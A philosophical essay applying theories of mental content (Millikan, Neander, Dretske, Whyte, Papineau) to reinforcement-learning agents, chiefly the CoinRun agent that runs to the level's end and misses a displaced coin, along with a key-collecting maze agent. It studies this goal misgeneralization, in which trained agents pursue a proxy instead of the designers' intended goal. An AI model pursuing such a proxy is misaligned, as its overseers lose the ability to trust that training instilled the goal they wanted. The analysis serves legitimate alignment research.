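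Papineau asks why the frog's state should represent only food. If a fly gives the frog an allergic reaction or contains something that sterilises it, eating the fly brings no biological advantage. So perhaps the state represents something that preserves health or helps the frog reproduce. Eating can also be disastrous when a crow is nearby, so by the same reasoning the state might mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan requires content to vary with the state, which excludes oxygen and gravity because they are present whether or not the state occurs. But this doesn't exclude crows and infections, which come and go. She could perhaps say that a crow harms the frog without stopping the prey-catching system from doing its job, but then the content depends on where we think that job ends.

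Neander starts from what the frog's visual system can respond to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Small, dark, moving things caused the frog's visual system to enter the state that led to a catch, but nutritional value never caused anything in that system. Selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had, so responding to food is not the system's function. Responding to small, dark things was useful because they were often nutritious, but for Neander this is a fact about the frog's evolution and not part of what the frog sees.

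Neander's best argument comes from the science of vision. Researchers want to explain how a brain gets from a pattern of light to a response, and the standard theories hold that a visual system represents an object's visible features before any hidden ones. If we said that the frog's state meant only "food", we would leave out the stage at which its brain sorts things by size, shade and movement. Neander and Peter Schulte both argue that theories like Millikan's assign the wrong contents for explaining vision.

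An informational theory also has to explain why the frog represents a thing in front of it and not the light on its retina. According to Neander, a perceptual state R represents C, and not some nearer cause P, on two conditions:

- Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

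The frog responds to moving things by responding to light. It does not respond to light by responding to moving things.

Papineau objects that functions are effects, and that detecting small dark things is not an effect. The frog's state causes it to shoot out its tongue, catch something small and dark, catch a fly and get food. We could call the first effect "shooting out the tongue in response to small dark things", but Papineau thinks we could equally well call it "shooting out the tongue in response to flies". Neander has a good answer. A fly sets off the response by being small, dark and moving, and a large pale fly would not set it off.

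Neander has a harder time explaining what goes wrong when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, because on her theory the frog sees the pellet correctly. Her theory still allows for perceptual error, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. But the mistake most people wanted the theory to explain was going for something inedible. Neander's supporters can reply that the frog saw correctly but failed to feed properly. This seems fair, and it suggests that consumer-based and informational theories are partly about different things.

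### Artiga's answer

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* proposes a third answer, distinct from Millikan's and Neander's. Artiga thinks Millikan is right to look at the consumer, because this excludes light and retinal images as what the state represents. But several of the fly's own properties helped the consumer succeed, including being small and being nutritious. He proposes that the state represents whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together.

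Artiga compares this with cystic fibrosis. The disease explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and low fertility, but neither symptom explains the other. Similarly, being a fly explains why something is small, has wings and is nutritious, but its small size does not explain why it is nutritious. Being a fly explains more of the other properties than any rival property does. Artiga concludes that, in a toad that hunts as the frog does, the state represents a fly.

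The rule works well for honeybees that collect water to cool their hive. What they collect is liquid, evaporates and cools the hive because it is water, and biologists do describe the bees as foraging for water. The rule works less well for animals with a varied diet. Dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids and leafhoppers, and none of these kinds explains the presence of the others. Artiga accepts that the dragonfly's state then represents a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper and so on, for which "bug" is a reasonable approximation. The same is true of the frog if, as Papineau says, any edible insect would do.

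Someone who agrees with Neander will also reject Artiga's starting point. He takes his list of properties from the consumer's successes, and the frog's visual system is no more sensitive to being a fly than to being food. So his proposal improves Millikan's theory without giving her opponents a reason to adopt it. He adds that the proposal may need some amendments for beliefs and desires.

### From seeing to wanting

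Neander applies her theory only to sensory and perceptual representations. It could hardly cover all thoughts, because tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow. Desires raise a similar problem, since people often want a drink when there is none nearby. Thirst has the function of responding to a shortage of water in the body, which is not what a thirsty person wants.

Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimus, show how easy it is to overlook this limit. They climb a hill every morning to see the red of the rising sun, and so avoid their predators. Pietroski says that if we planted a red flag among the predators, the kimus would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts that on her theory their state nevertheless represents that there are fewer predators in that direction. Carolyn Price defends this verdict by arguing that wanting to avoid predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting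 to look at something red, but that desire doesn't explain well why they would approach the flag. Neander's theory implies that the kimus *see* red, but we also need a theory of desire to conclude that they *want* to see it.

Fred Dretske, whose theory of belief is also informational, offers one in his book *Explaining Behavior*. His bird, described earlier, learned to peck at red pellets because it had an internal state that correlated with them, but it would not have learned this if the pellets had tasted of nothing. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains that Dretske identifies a pure desire for R with a tendency to form links between an internal indicator and a movement when the movement results in R. On this view, a desire is for whatever it makes reinforcing. If the bird's hunger makes food reinforcing, so that getting food makes the bird more likely to repeat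 what it has just done, then its hunger is a desire for food.

Dretske uses beliefs and desires to explain how the bird came to be wired to peck, rather than why it pecks at a particular moment. Similarly, a drop in temperature makes a thermostat turn on the heating, but the drop turns on the heating rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way. Millikan would ask what the bird's hunger has the function of bringing about, while Dretske asks which outcomes hunger allows to shape the bird's habits. The answer to both questions is probably food.

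Ludwig raises two problems. The first is that someone who believes you have insulted him might hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, so a desire can't just be a tendency to connect one internal state with one movement. The second is that a learning mechanism responds only to proximal stimuli, the ones that reach the animal directly, such as a taste on the tongue. It is then unclear why the bird desires food and not the taste, which is the same problem as the one about light on the retina.

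*Content, intention, and explanation* objects that even if Dretske can explain single pieces of behaviour, he has trouble with long sequences whose parts contribute to a goal. Reinforcement learning partly meets this objection. The agent at the fork learned to go right because of the chest that came afterwards, although going right had never itself earned a point.

Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a complete theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the theory holds that for an organism to desire p is for it "to use representations of p to ...". Schroeder thinks neuroscience can discover the nature of desire, just as chemistry discovered the nature of water. In people, he identifies desires with the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and produces a kind of unconscious learning. Action and pleasure are normal effects of this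 system but are not essential to desire.

On this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. The encyclopedia remarks that this is likely to seem outlandish. Haas also points out in *Reinforcement learning*, and Schroeder accepts, that his theory covers only what we want for its own sake. It doesn't cover, for example, wanting to smell the cat litter to find out how urgently it needs cleaning. Haas prefers to say that an organism desires something if it unconsciously attributes either reward or expected value to it. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding in itself, but it has expected value for someone who is going to drink the coffee.

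Schroeder's theory handles desires for remote objects better than Dretske's. His example is wanting one's father to be happy, which is not a sensory stimulus like a taste. On his theory, what a desire is for depends on what the representation that drives the learning is about. He therefore needs a theory of content for that representation, so Millikan and Neander's disagreement about perception could become a disagreement about goals. Suppose that an animal's learning depends on a state that responds to sweetness, and that its ancestors benefited from sweet things because they contained energy. The animal wants something sweet if we combine Schroeder's theory with Neander's, but it may want something rich in energy if we use Millikan's instead.

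### The CoinRun agent step by step

Neither Millikan nor Neander applies her theory to CoinRun in these works, and the internal state described below is invented. As with the frog's state, what triggers it differs from what makes it useful.

1. Suppose that a pattern of activity, W, occurs in the middle of the network whenever the tall wall at the right-hand end comes into view, and that W makes running right more likely.
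2. The earlier layers produce W from the picture on the screen, and the later layers use it to choose a move.
3. In training, running right when the wall was in view took the character to the coin. Reward followed, and the updates strengthened both the response of the earlier layers to the wall and the influence of W on the later ones.
4. By Millikan's rule, W represents a coin ahead, because the later layers needed a coin ahead in order to succeed. W also directs the agent to do whatever the later layers have the function of doing with it.
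5. By Neander's rule, W represents a wall ahead. The earlier layers did not produce W in response to coins, so training can't have preserved them for doing so.

If the coin is now somewhere else and the wall comes into view, W is false according to Millikan's theory and true according to Neander's. This is a real disagreement about what the agent perceives. The wall had been set aside because removing it while keeping the character's movements the same would not have affected the reward. But if the wall triggers W, removing it would have affected the movements, so the wall can still be what the agent perceives.

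Dretske discussed a similar case in nature. Some ocean bacteria that oxygen would kill contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria's magnets then seem to misrepresent where the oxygen-free sediment is, but we could also say that they correctly indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske once proposed that a creature can represent something determinately only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, without limit. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the number of ways is limited. His reply also applies to the CoinRun agent, which stops learning when its designers freeze the weights.

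Each theory needs a further premise to derive a goal from W. On Millikan's theory, we have to decide how far the function of the later layers extends. If their function was only to move the character right, W directs the agent to run right. If it also included getting the coin by moving right, W directs the agent to get the coin. This is the problem of choosing among a series of effects, and what the agent perceives doesn't help to solve it.

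Neander's theory leaves an agent's goal open unless we add the premise that the agent pursues the things its perceptual states represent. That premise would take us from "there is a wall ahead" to "the agent wants to reach the wall". It is false as a general rule, since the frog escapes from the large looming things it sees, and the CoinRun agent presumably represents enemies without pursuing them. Neander doesn't need the premise, so one could accept both her account of what the agent sees and Millikan's account of what it is after. The agent would then run to the right when it sees a wall, in order to get a coin.

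Neander's verdict also depends on what the network's earlier layers learned to respond to. The coin was beside the wall in every training level, so they may have learned to respond to the two together. W would then represent a coin next to a wall, and might not occur in levels where the coin is elsewhere.

Artiga's rule adds little here, because the coin is the only candidate on the list of properties that explain the agent's success. Running right could succeed only if there was a coin on the character's route. A coin halfway along would have worked just as well, so neither the wall nor the end of the level belongs on the list. If the end of the level were included, the rule would give a different answer, since the level generator presumably placed both the wall and the coin there because it was the end.

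For Dretske and Schroeder we have to look somewhere else in the system.

1. The relevant state is whatever determined which outcomes strengthened the agent's habits. In CoinRun this was the reward program, working through the training algorithm.
2. W was the indicator and running right was the movement. The algorithm strengthened the link between them.
3. It did so when running right led to reward, and the program gave the reward when the character touched the coin.
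4. By Dretske's rule, the system that learned had a desire for the coin if we count the reward program as part of it. If we count only the algorithm and the network, its desire was for reward, because a number was all that the algorithm received.
5. By Schroeder's rule, the system desired the coin if a representation of touching the coin drove the learning. The game program kept track of the coin and the character, so the answer depends on whether we count its records as the agent's own representations.

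Both verdicts depend on the premise that the training machinery is part of the agent, which we earlier found some reason to reject. Without that machinery, the CoinRun agent has no desires on either theory, because nothing in the policy determines what will strengthen its habits. It also has none in deployment, because once its weights are frozen, nothing can reinforce its behavior. It then wants neither the coin nor the wall, even though it runs right as reliably as before. On Butlin's view, however, a frozen agent can keep its goal.

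The two theories are more useful for the twins that trained with different reward programs. Before anyone scatters the coins, one learning system already tends to form habits that lead to coins, and the other tends to form habits that lead to a place. This explains why the twins would develop differently if training resumed. On Dretske's theory, we can say that they wanted different things all along, but the difference is in their reward programs and not in their networks.

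Haas's theory gives a different result because it also counts expected value. The critic, which estimated future reward during training, may have given high estimates to pictures where the wall was close. If the critic was part of the agent, the agent wanted to be near the wall the way a coffee drinker wants to grind the beans. But the policy can choose its moves without the critic, so the deployed agent may have lost its desires on this theory too.

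### An agent that tracks the coin without using it

Suppose the network also contains a pattern of activity, K, that varies with the coin's position, even in levels where the coin has moved. Researchers can read the coin's position from K, but suppressing K doesn't change the agent's moves.

On Millikan's theory, this agent does not represent the coin, because no consumer uses K for anything, so it would be wrong to say that the agent sees the coin and doesn't care about it. Neander's theory gives the same result if K never influenced the agent's moves. Responding to coins then made no difference to the reward, so training did not preserve K for responding to them, and K merely carries information about the coin, as smoke does about fire. But if K helped the character reach coins early in training, before the later layers came to rely on W alone, the earlier layers might still have the function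 of responding to coins, unless only recent selection counts. We could then say that the agent perceives the coin and runs past it.

None of this would give the agent a desire for the coin. On Dretske's theory, K is not even a belief, since it never gained control of a movement. Only Schroeder's theory allows K to give the agent a desire without affecting any movement. If the learning machinery used K to determine when to reward the agent, the agent would want the coin before it had learned to do anything to get it, like the creature that can't move.

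Finding K in a trained network would therefore show an engineer only that information about the coin's position had reached the middle of the network. That would make it less likely that the agent ran past the coin because it couldn't see it, but it wouldn't show that the agent was trying to reach the coin. A better test would be to alter each pattern while the character was running and see whether the character changed course, which it would do only when W was altered.

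## Can the content of beliefs be built up from desires?

A desire for bread makes someone walk to a shop only if they believe the shop sells bread, and the walk gets them bread only if the belief is true. If we knew what the desire was for, we could work out what the belief was about by asking when acting on the belief would satisfy the desire. This requires an account of desires that doesn't rely on beliefs. Reinforcement learning seems to offer one, since reward makes an agent more likely to repeat what it has just done, much as getting what one wants often does.

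### Beliefs as conditions for success

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that behaving this way might be all there is to believing that they are poisonous. In the 1990s J. T. Whyte developed this idea into a theory called success semantics. According to this theory, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it causes would satisfy the agent's desires.

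*Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) illustrates how the theory explains error. Someone who wants to give an animal something it will like sees a cat on a dark night, takes it for a dog and puts out dog food. The dog food would have satisfied their desire if the animal had been a dog, so they believed that it was a dog, and the belief was false. A belief's content depends on what the belief would lead to, not on its history, so even Swampman could have beliefs.

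An action usually depends on many beliefs. Someone who owns a laptop and goes home to use it will fail if it is at a friend's house, but that doesn't make their belief that they own a laptop false. Whyte therefore starts with the whole set of beliefs behind an action, and identifies the content of a single belief with what is common to all the sets that could include it. But the action can fail even if all the beliefs are true, since the laptop may have broken without the owner knowing. Whyte replies that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will prevent them from succeeding, but people often act when they are unsure of success.

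Bence Nanay suggested the weaker condition that true representations make success more probable. He applied it only to simple states that guide movement, but Shojaeenejad extends it to beliefs in general. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) argues that success semantics has unsolved problems.

### One equation with two unknowns

This theory pairs naturally with the view that a desire is for whatever would result from acting on it if the agent's beliefs were true. But then we explain beliefs through desires and desires through beliefs. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) compares this to trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns. From x + y = 10 we can find y if we know x, but the equation alone gives us neither. Here the equation corresponds to the principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them, which both definitions express.

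*The Teleological Theory of Representation*, the chapter that contains this comparison, adds that many assignments of content fit the principle equally well. If one assignment fits, we can swap the things the agent's thoughts refer to and get another that fits, as long as we make the same swap in beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman goes to the fridge because she wants cherries and believes there are some inside. If we swap cherries and olives, then on this new interpretation she wants olives and believes there are olives in the fridge. If that belief were true, going to the fridge would get her olives, so the principle still holds. Her disappointment at finding olives would count against this interpretation only if we had an independent account of what satisfies a desire.

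We can do the same with the CoinRun agent by exchanging the coin and the wall. On one interpretation, the agent wants the coin and believes that the coin is at the right-hand end. On the other, it wants the wall and believes that the wall is there. Moving the coin doesn't help us choose between them, because the agent's behavior is consistent with the principle on both. On the first interpretation, its belief is now false and it fails to get what it wants, while on the second, its belief is still true and it succeeds.

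One could reply that scientific theories often define several terms together by describing how the things they refer to interact. Shojaeenejad answers that the two definitions don't contain enough information for this. We learn from them only that there are two kinds of state, which combine to cause behaviour that gives one kind a certain property when the other kind has some other property. We couldn't even tell which states were the beliefs and which were the desires.

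### Starting from functions

Papineau breaks the circle by using selected-effects functions to determine what desires are for. Beliefs have no characteristic results of their own, but help to bring about whatever the accompanying desires are for. A belief's content is therefore the condition under which the actions it prompts would achieve what those desires are for.

This also explains how a belief can be useful when it is false. Perhaps natural selection has disposed people to believe before a fight that they won't get hurt, even when they probably will, because people who believe this don't flinch. If a belief were about whatever condition made it biologically useful, this one could be true of someone about to be injured. Papineau imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unscratched than win. The belief gets him to fight, which may improve his chances of having descendants, but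 it counts as the belief that he won't get hurt because it gets him what he wants only if he escapes injury.

Papineau allows that learning, like evolution, can select desires, so his theory could apply to a trained agent. But it would not help us choose between outcomes that always occurred together in training, because it relies on the same facts about selection that left the choice open before.

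### What makes a desire go away

Whyte wanted to explain the content of some desires, which he called basic, by their present effects. He started from Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire goes away when we get what we want. This isn't enough, because a disgusting video can take away someone's appetite without being what they were hungry for. Whyte added that getting what we want also strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. If someone who is hungry at midnight orders a meal from an all-night restaurant, they become more likely to order from it the next time they are hungry late at night, whereas watching the video doesn't make them more likely to watch it again when they are hungry.

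On this account, a basic desire is for an outcome O if O would reinforcingly satisfy it, which means that O would

- make the desire stop influencing behaviour, and
- do so in a way that strengthens the tendency to act as the agent did to bring O about.

Dretske relies on what has reinforced an animal's behaviour in the past, whereas Whyte asks what would reinforce it. On Whyte's account, Swampman could therefore want to sit down even though he has never sat on anything.

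Some desires can't be basic. For example, satisfying a desire to be cremated can't make someone more likely to repeat the action that led to it, because they are already dead. To explain the content of such desires, Whyte uses basic desires to fix the content of some beliefs, then uses those beliefs to fix the content of further desires.

He also saw that even a simple desire for cherries causes trouble. Suppose a woman wants to eat real cherries because she thinks they are healthier, but a seller gives her imitation ones that taste the same. Her desire goes away and she becomes more likely to return to that seller, although she didn't get what she wanted. Or suppose she wants to have some cherries and somebody slips a few into her handbag without her noticing. She now has what she wanted, but her desire persists and she doesn't become more likely to repeat anything she did.

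Whyte replied that a desire's content is what would reinforcingly satisfy it in normal conditions. He proposed that the outcome must remain reinforcingly satisfying however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, the woman would recognize the imitation cherries and notice the ones in her handbag. Whyte did not define normal conditions as the usual ones, since people might usually be mistaken. Defining them as the conditions in which a desire goes away only when the person has got what they wanted would be circular.

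Anandi Hattiangadi objected that this is circular too, because we can't say what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what they want. As Shojaeenejad points out, Whyte could try to avoid this by counting any increase in the ability to tell things apart as an improvement. But being able to distinguish microscopic events has no bearing on a desire for cherries. To pick out the abilities that do, we would already have to know that the desire was for cherries. Better senses might also change the desire itself, so that the woman came to want only a particular variety. And they wouldn't help if she were paralysed and somebody forced her to swallow the cherries she wanted, because she would have no behaviour to strengthen.

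Papineau doubts that either half of the definition fits ordinary desires. Eating salted peanuts can make people want more of them, and failing to get something can make them stop wanting it. Whyte reasonably answers the peanut example by saying that someone who wants another cup of tea after finishing the first has a new desire. But Papineau has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop without coming to want to visit the shop for its own sake. He thinks reinforcement is a relatively primitive way of producing behaviour, and that creatures who can work out how to get what they want need it less.

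He also has a more technical objection. True beliefs lead to success only if the agent reasons validly from them, and valid reasoning is normally defined as reasoning that preserves truth. So a theory that explains truth through success seems to presuppose truth. Papineau can say that our reasoning mechanisms have the function of producing true beliefs from true beliefs, and then explain truth and validity together by the functions of the whole system. Whyte's account of desires doesn't by itself include a similar explanation.

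### Wanting a taste

Shojaeenejad keeps Whyte's definition but applies it to simpler desires. A desire for cherries can go away because someone falsely believes they have eaten cherries, but a desire for a cherry-like taste goes away when the person has the taste, whatever they believe about it. Imitation cherries are no longer a counterexample, because they provide the taste that this desire is for. Someone who thinks they want only real cherries might discover, from how well imitations satisfy their craving, that they also want the taste.

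Shojaeenejad calls these immediate desires (also known as sensory inclinations). They are desires for states of the agent itself, because the mechanism that ends the desire has to respond directly to what is desired rather than to signs that might mislead it. The states need not be conscious. Shojaeenejad thinks that even an elaborate thermostat that could order fuel and learn from its successes might have immediate desires.

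The forced feeding is still awkward, since the paralysed woman gets the taste without doing anything. Shojaeenejad answers that satisfying the desire only has to *tend* to strengthen whatever led to the satisfaction. If she had caused the feeding by pressing a button, she would have become more likely to press it again.

The contents of other beliefs and desires are then built on these in levels. Someone's belief that the juice in the fridge tastes of cherries combines with a desire for that taste to make them drink it. The belief's content is the condition under which drinking the juice would probably produce the taste. Beliefs about which juices taste of cherries can combine with a further desire to make the person fetch a bottle of a certain brand. That desire is for what fetching the bottle would probably bring about if the beliefs were true, such as having cherry-tasting juice in the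 fridge. At the next level, a belief that the supermarket sells the brand gets its content partly from the desire for a bottle.

At each level, we use only contents we have already explained. Reinforcing satisfaction determines the content of only the immediate desires, so at a higher level someone can want real cherries and still be fooled by imitations.

Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, argues that Whyte's original version of this construction can't proceed beyond the first beliefs. Whyte defined a belief's content by the success of the actions it would cause with *any* desire. If a belief combines only with basic desires, we can find its content, but we can't use it to work out what any other desire is for. If it also combines with other desires, we need to know what those desires are for before we can find its content.

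Shojaeenejad's levels seem to avoid this problem, because only immediate desires fix the content of the first beliefs. But those beliefs may then have less content than we expected. If only taste matters, believing that there is cherry juice in the fridge is no different from believing that there is a perfect imitation. A person could come to distinguish the two only at a higher level.

### The levels in a reinforcement learner

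None of these works discusses CoinRun, and we have to alter the agent before the theory fits it. Suppose that the agent receives its reward as an internal signal and that its weights continue to change. A state H switches on at the start of each level and off when the signal arrives. Whatever the character did to bring about the signal becomes more probable the next time H is on. Suppose also that a locked door stands between the character and the coin, and that the agent has the following states:

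| State | What it does | Content |
|---|---|---|
| H, an immediate desire | Keeps the agent trying until the signal arrives | The signal arrives |
| M, a first-level belief | Combines with H to make the character take the key to the door and go through | The key opens the door |
| O, a second-level desire | Combines with M to make the character take the key to the door, or with a different belief to make it press a switch | The door is open |
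| K, a second-level belief | Combines with O to make the character climb to a ledge | The key is on the ledge |

H gets its content from reinforcing satisfaction. M represents the key as opening the door because the character's behaviour would lead to the signal if the key did open the door. O is a desire for an open door because the key and the switch would each open the door if the agent's beliefs about them were true. The character might try to open the door even in a level where opening it brought no signal. So although the construction starts with a desire for reward, the agent's other desires need not be desires for means to reward.

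### Where the real agent differs

The reward was an internal state of the original CoinRun agent only if we count the training program as part of the agent. If we don't, the policy had no access to the only thing it could have immediately wanted, according to the theory.

The reward also didn't switch off anything like H. Touching the coin ended the level, but an agent can stop because the game is over without having lost a desire. In other games, the agent keeps scoring points and carries on as before. Whyte could say that each point satisfies one desire and that another takes its place, as with the cups of tea. But a network that responds to each picture separately need not contain anything that stops when a point arrives and then starts again.

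The strengthening of behaviour is a better match, though it faded once the critic had learned to predict the reward. If a desire required reinforcement every time, an agent would lose its desire for reward by becoming good at getting it. Shojaeenejad avoids this problem by requiring only a tendency to reinforce, since an unexpected reward would still have strengthened the behaviour that led to it.

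Deployment is a more serious problem. On this account, as on Dretske's, an agent with frozen weights has none of the desires that depend on reinforcement. Here those are the immediate desires, and all other contents depend on them, so the agent's beliefs and higher-level desires lose their contents too.

Whyte's "would" helps only if we specify which reward program would be used if someone resumed training, because the program determines which behaviour reward would strengthen. This is also true of the twins with identical weights. We could choose the program that originally trained each twin, but we would then be relying on history, as Papineau does. An agent with a memory might avoid the problem if an internal signal could end a drive and make the agent repeat, later in the same episode, what had just worked. It would then meet Whyte's conditions without any change to its weights.

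### The coin and the wall again

If the altered agent plays a level with no door, and the coin is on a ledge that the character doesn't have to cross, the character runs past the coin to the right-hand end, no signal arrives, and H stays on. The agent has failed to get what it immediately wanted, and its belief about how to get it was false. This resembles the suggestion that the original agent wanted the coin but was wrong about where it was, except that this agent wanted the signal.

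The coin and the wall matter because they affect whether the belief is true. Running right leads to the signal wherever the coin is if the program rewards reaching the spot in front of the wall, but only when the coin is on the character's route if the program rewards touching the coin. Two altered agents with the same weights would have the same immediate desire even if they were in different programs. Similarly, people can want the same cherry-like taste whether they live in a town where only cherries have it or in one where only imitations do.

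The agent might also have a higher-level desire for the coin or for the right-hand end. Success semantics concerns what a state would do, so we can consider game levels that never occurred in training. A state that steered the character to the coin by whatever route the agent believed led there would be a desire for the coin. A state that steered the character to the right-hand end in the same way, wherever the coin was, would seem to be a desire for the end.

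But we could still interpret the second state as a desire for the coin if the agent always believed that the coin was at the end. We can test that interpretation only if the agent has a belief about the coin's position that could change and that we can identify. Levels where the coin is at the end don't help, because a run that is certain to reach the coin is also certain to reach the end. As Chandler notes, when true beliefs guarantee that an action will bring about what someone wants, they can guarantee many other results too.

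The theory therefore replaces the original question with two others: what causes the agent's reward signal, and whether the agent has further desires that can combine with different beliefs. We can answer the first by reading the reward program, but we would have to study the network to answer the second. If the original CoinRun agent had only pushmi-pullyu states, it had no such desires, and success semantics gives us no reason to say that it wanted either the coin or the wall.

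## Is an agent that pursues a proxy malfunctioning?

When the CoinRun agent runs past a displaced coin to the right-hand end of the level, it fails to do what its designers intended. The agent may have made a mistake or have a fault, but it may also have done exactly what it wanted.

### Four descriptions of the same run

Perhaps the agent wants to touch the coin and falsely believes that the coin is at the right-hand end. This requires two internal states, a desire that is satisfied if and only if the character touches the coin and a belief that is true if and only if the coin is at the end. Running right would satisfy the desire if the belief were true.

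Perhaps the agent wants the coin and has no false belief about where it is, but the mechanism that controls its movements is faulty. On the selected-effects theory, a part malfunctions if it can't perform its function even in the conditions in which its predecessors performed it. A component might have the function of steering the character towards the coin but send it to the right regardless of where the coin is. Nobody would have noticed the fault in training, just as a driver might not notice jammed steering on a straight road.

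Alternatively, every part of the agent may be working as it did in training, but outside Normal conditions, which are the circumstances that explain how running right used to lead to the coin. One such circumstance was the coin's position on the character's route. This description refers only to functions and their conditions, so it could be true of an agent with no beliefs or desires.

Finally, the agent may want to reach the right-hand end. Getting there satisfies this desire, so the agent has made no mistake and is not faulty, although its designers wanted something else.

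On all four descriptions, the agent does well in training and then runs past displaced coins. The times it does get a displaced coin don't help us choose between the descriptions either. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, reports that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper attributes the small difference to the standard agent having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which doesn't require any interest in coins.

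### Exchanging a false belief for a different desire

If a man walks to a shop that is closed, he may want bread and think that the shop is open, or he may only want a walk. We can often explain behaviour equally well by a false belief or by a different desire. To see what each explanation costs, let G be the agent's goal, B its belief about where the coin is, and τ its observed path. Then

P(G, B | τ) ∝ P(τ | G, B) · P(B | G) · P(G)

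Suppose that before watching the agent, we think its goal is nine times as likely to be the coin as the right-hand end, because the program rewarded touching coins. Suppose also that an agent that wanted the coin would have a 0.2 probability of wrongly believing that the coin was at the end. An agent with that belief would run to the end just as reliably as one that wanted to be there. After one such run, the odds in favor of the coin fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1 (9 × 0.2 = 1.8).

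Whether repeated failures lower the odds depends on why the agent was wrong. If each false belief is a separate accident, the odds after n runs are 9 × 0.2ⁿ to 1, which is 0.36 to 1 after two runs and about 0.07 to 1 after three. But if the agent assumes in every level that the coin is at the end, we have to allow for that assumption only once, and the odds stay at 1.8 to 1 however many runs we watch. An agent that had only ever found coins at the end could easily make this systematic mistake.

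Another game used by Langosco and colleagues allows the same exchange. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It may have wanted keys, or it may have wanted to open chests and falsely believed that it would need every key, as it had in training. Sometimes it also spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. This behavior fits neither description well, unless the agent mistook the display for part of the maze.

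If we could always attribute a false belief to an agent, we could say that any agent wanted anything. A belief should explain more than the one piece of behaviour that led us to attribute it, and it should usually respond to evidence. This is a problem for the claim that the CoinRun agent falsely believes the coin is at the end of the level. Its network has no memory, so it can't be relying on an outdated memory of where the coin was. It would have to conclude from each new picture that the coin was at the end, even when the picture showed the coin right in front of the character.

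The network may not represent the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a second policy to decide, from the CoinRun agent's internal states, when the agent should ask for help. The second policy learned to ask near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. This evidence is indirect and comes from a late layer of the network, so earlier layers could still contain information about the coin. If the agent has no representation of the coin, it can't desire the coin or have a false belief about it.

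### The case for malfunction

Someone who thinks the agent malfunctioned can appeal to its history. Training preserved running to the right because it led to the coin, so that behaviour had the function of getting the coin. An agent that runs past the coin fails to perform that function. The failure is by the agent's own standard, because the standard comes from what preserved the behaviour rather than from what the designers wanted.

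An agent's skill at pursuing a proxy doesn't show that the agent is working properly. In a pollen allergy, the immune system recognizes pollen and mounts a vigorous, coordinated response. Doctors still call this a disorder, because the response is supposed to protect the body from threats and pollen is harmless.

But something can fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. When someone is drowning, their lungs fail to oxygenate their blood, although there may be nothing wrong with the lungs. On Millikan's theory, the lungs are in order if they would still oxygenate the blood in air, because earlier lungs did so when there was air to breathe. An item can fail because its structure is abnormal or because it is not in Normal conditions, and only an abnormal structure makes the failure a malfunction. When a bar magnet leads Dretske's bacteria to their death, the tiny magnets inside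 them need not be defective either.

Under Neander's criterion, which identifies the part at fault for a failure, the network seems to be malfunctioning when the character misses the coin, since no other part of the game is at fault. But lungs that fail to oxygenate the blood under water are not at fault, because they have no air, and the coin's new position may similarly mean that the network lacks the conditions it needs to work.

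Whether the agent is malfunctioning depends on how it got coins in training. If the network had a mechanism that found the coin and steered towards it, we can explain its past successes by the presence of a coin it could reach. Missing a coin in plain view would then be a malfunction. If the network had only a habit of running right, we also have to include in the explanation that the coin lay on the character's route, so missing a coin elsewhere is not a malfunction. The agent's history can therefore make getting the coin the standard of success without making every miss a malfunction.

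Another reason to doubt that the CoinRun agent is broken is that its designers froze its weights after training. The agent that misses the coin is therefore physically the same as the one that reliably reached it, whereas a heart with a torn valve differs physically from hearts that pumped well.

One could reply that the fault was there from the start, because training produced a defective coin-finder. This reply faces an objection from Paul Sheldon Davies, who argued that selected-effects theories leave no room for malfunction. If membership in a functional kind requires a certain capacity, an item that lacks the capacity is not a member, so it cannot be a defective one. In *Malfunction defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2017) says that historical theories need adjusting to meet the objection, and proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind. For a heart that cannot pump, we can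 at least appeal to its descent from hearts that pumped. But if no part of the network ever steered towards coins, it is hard to see why we should call it a defective coin-finder rather than a sound mechanism for running right.

Millikan suggests another way the fault could have arisen. A device working in conditions that are not Normal for it may make things with an abnormal structure, which can't perform the functions they derive from it. Suppose the training algorithm has the function of producing agents that get coins wherever the coins are. Then levels with the coin always at the end were poor conditions for it to work in, and the CoinRun agent is a defective product. This is a fair criticism of the agent as an artifact, like saying that a key is badly cut. But the algorithm would have that function only because its designers wanted such agents, so the agent would be falling short of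 their standard, not its own.

### The case for faithful pursuit

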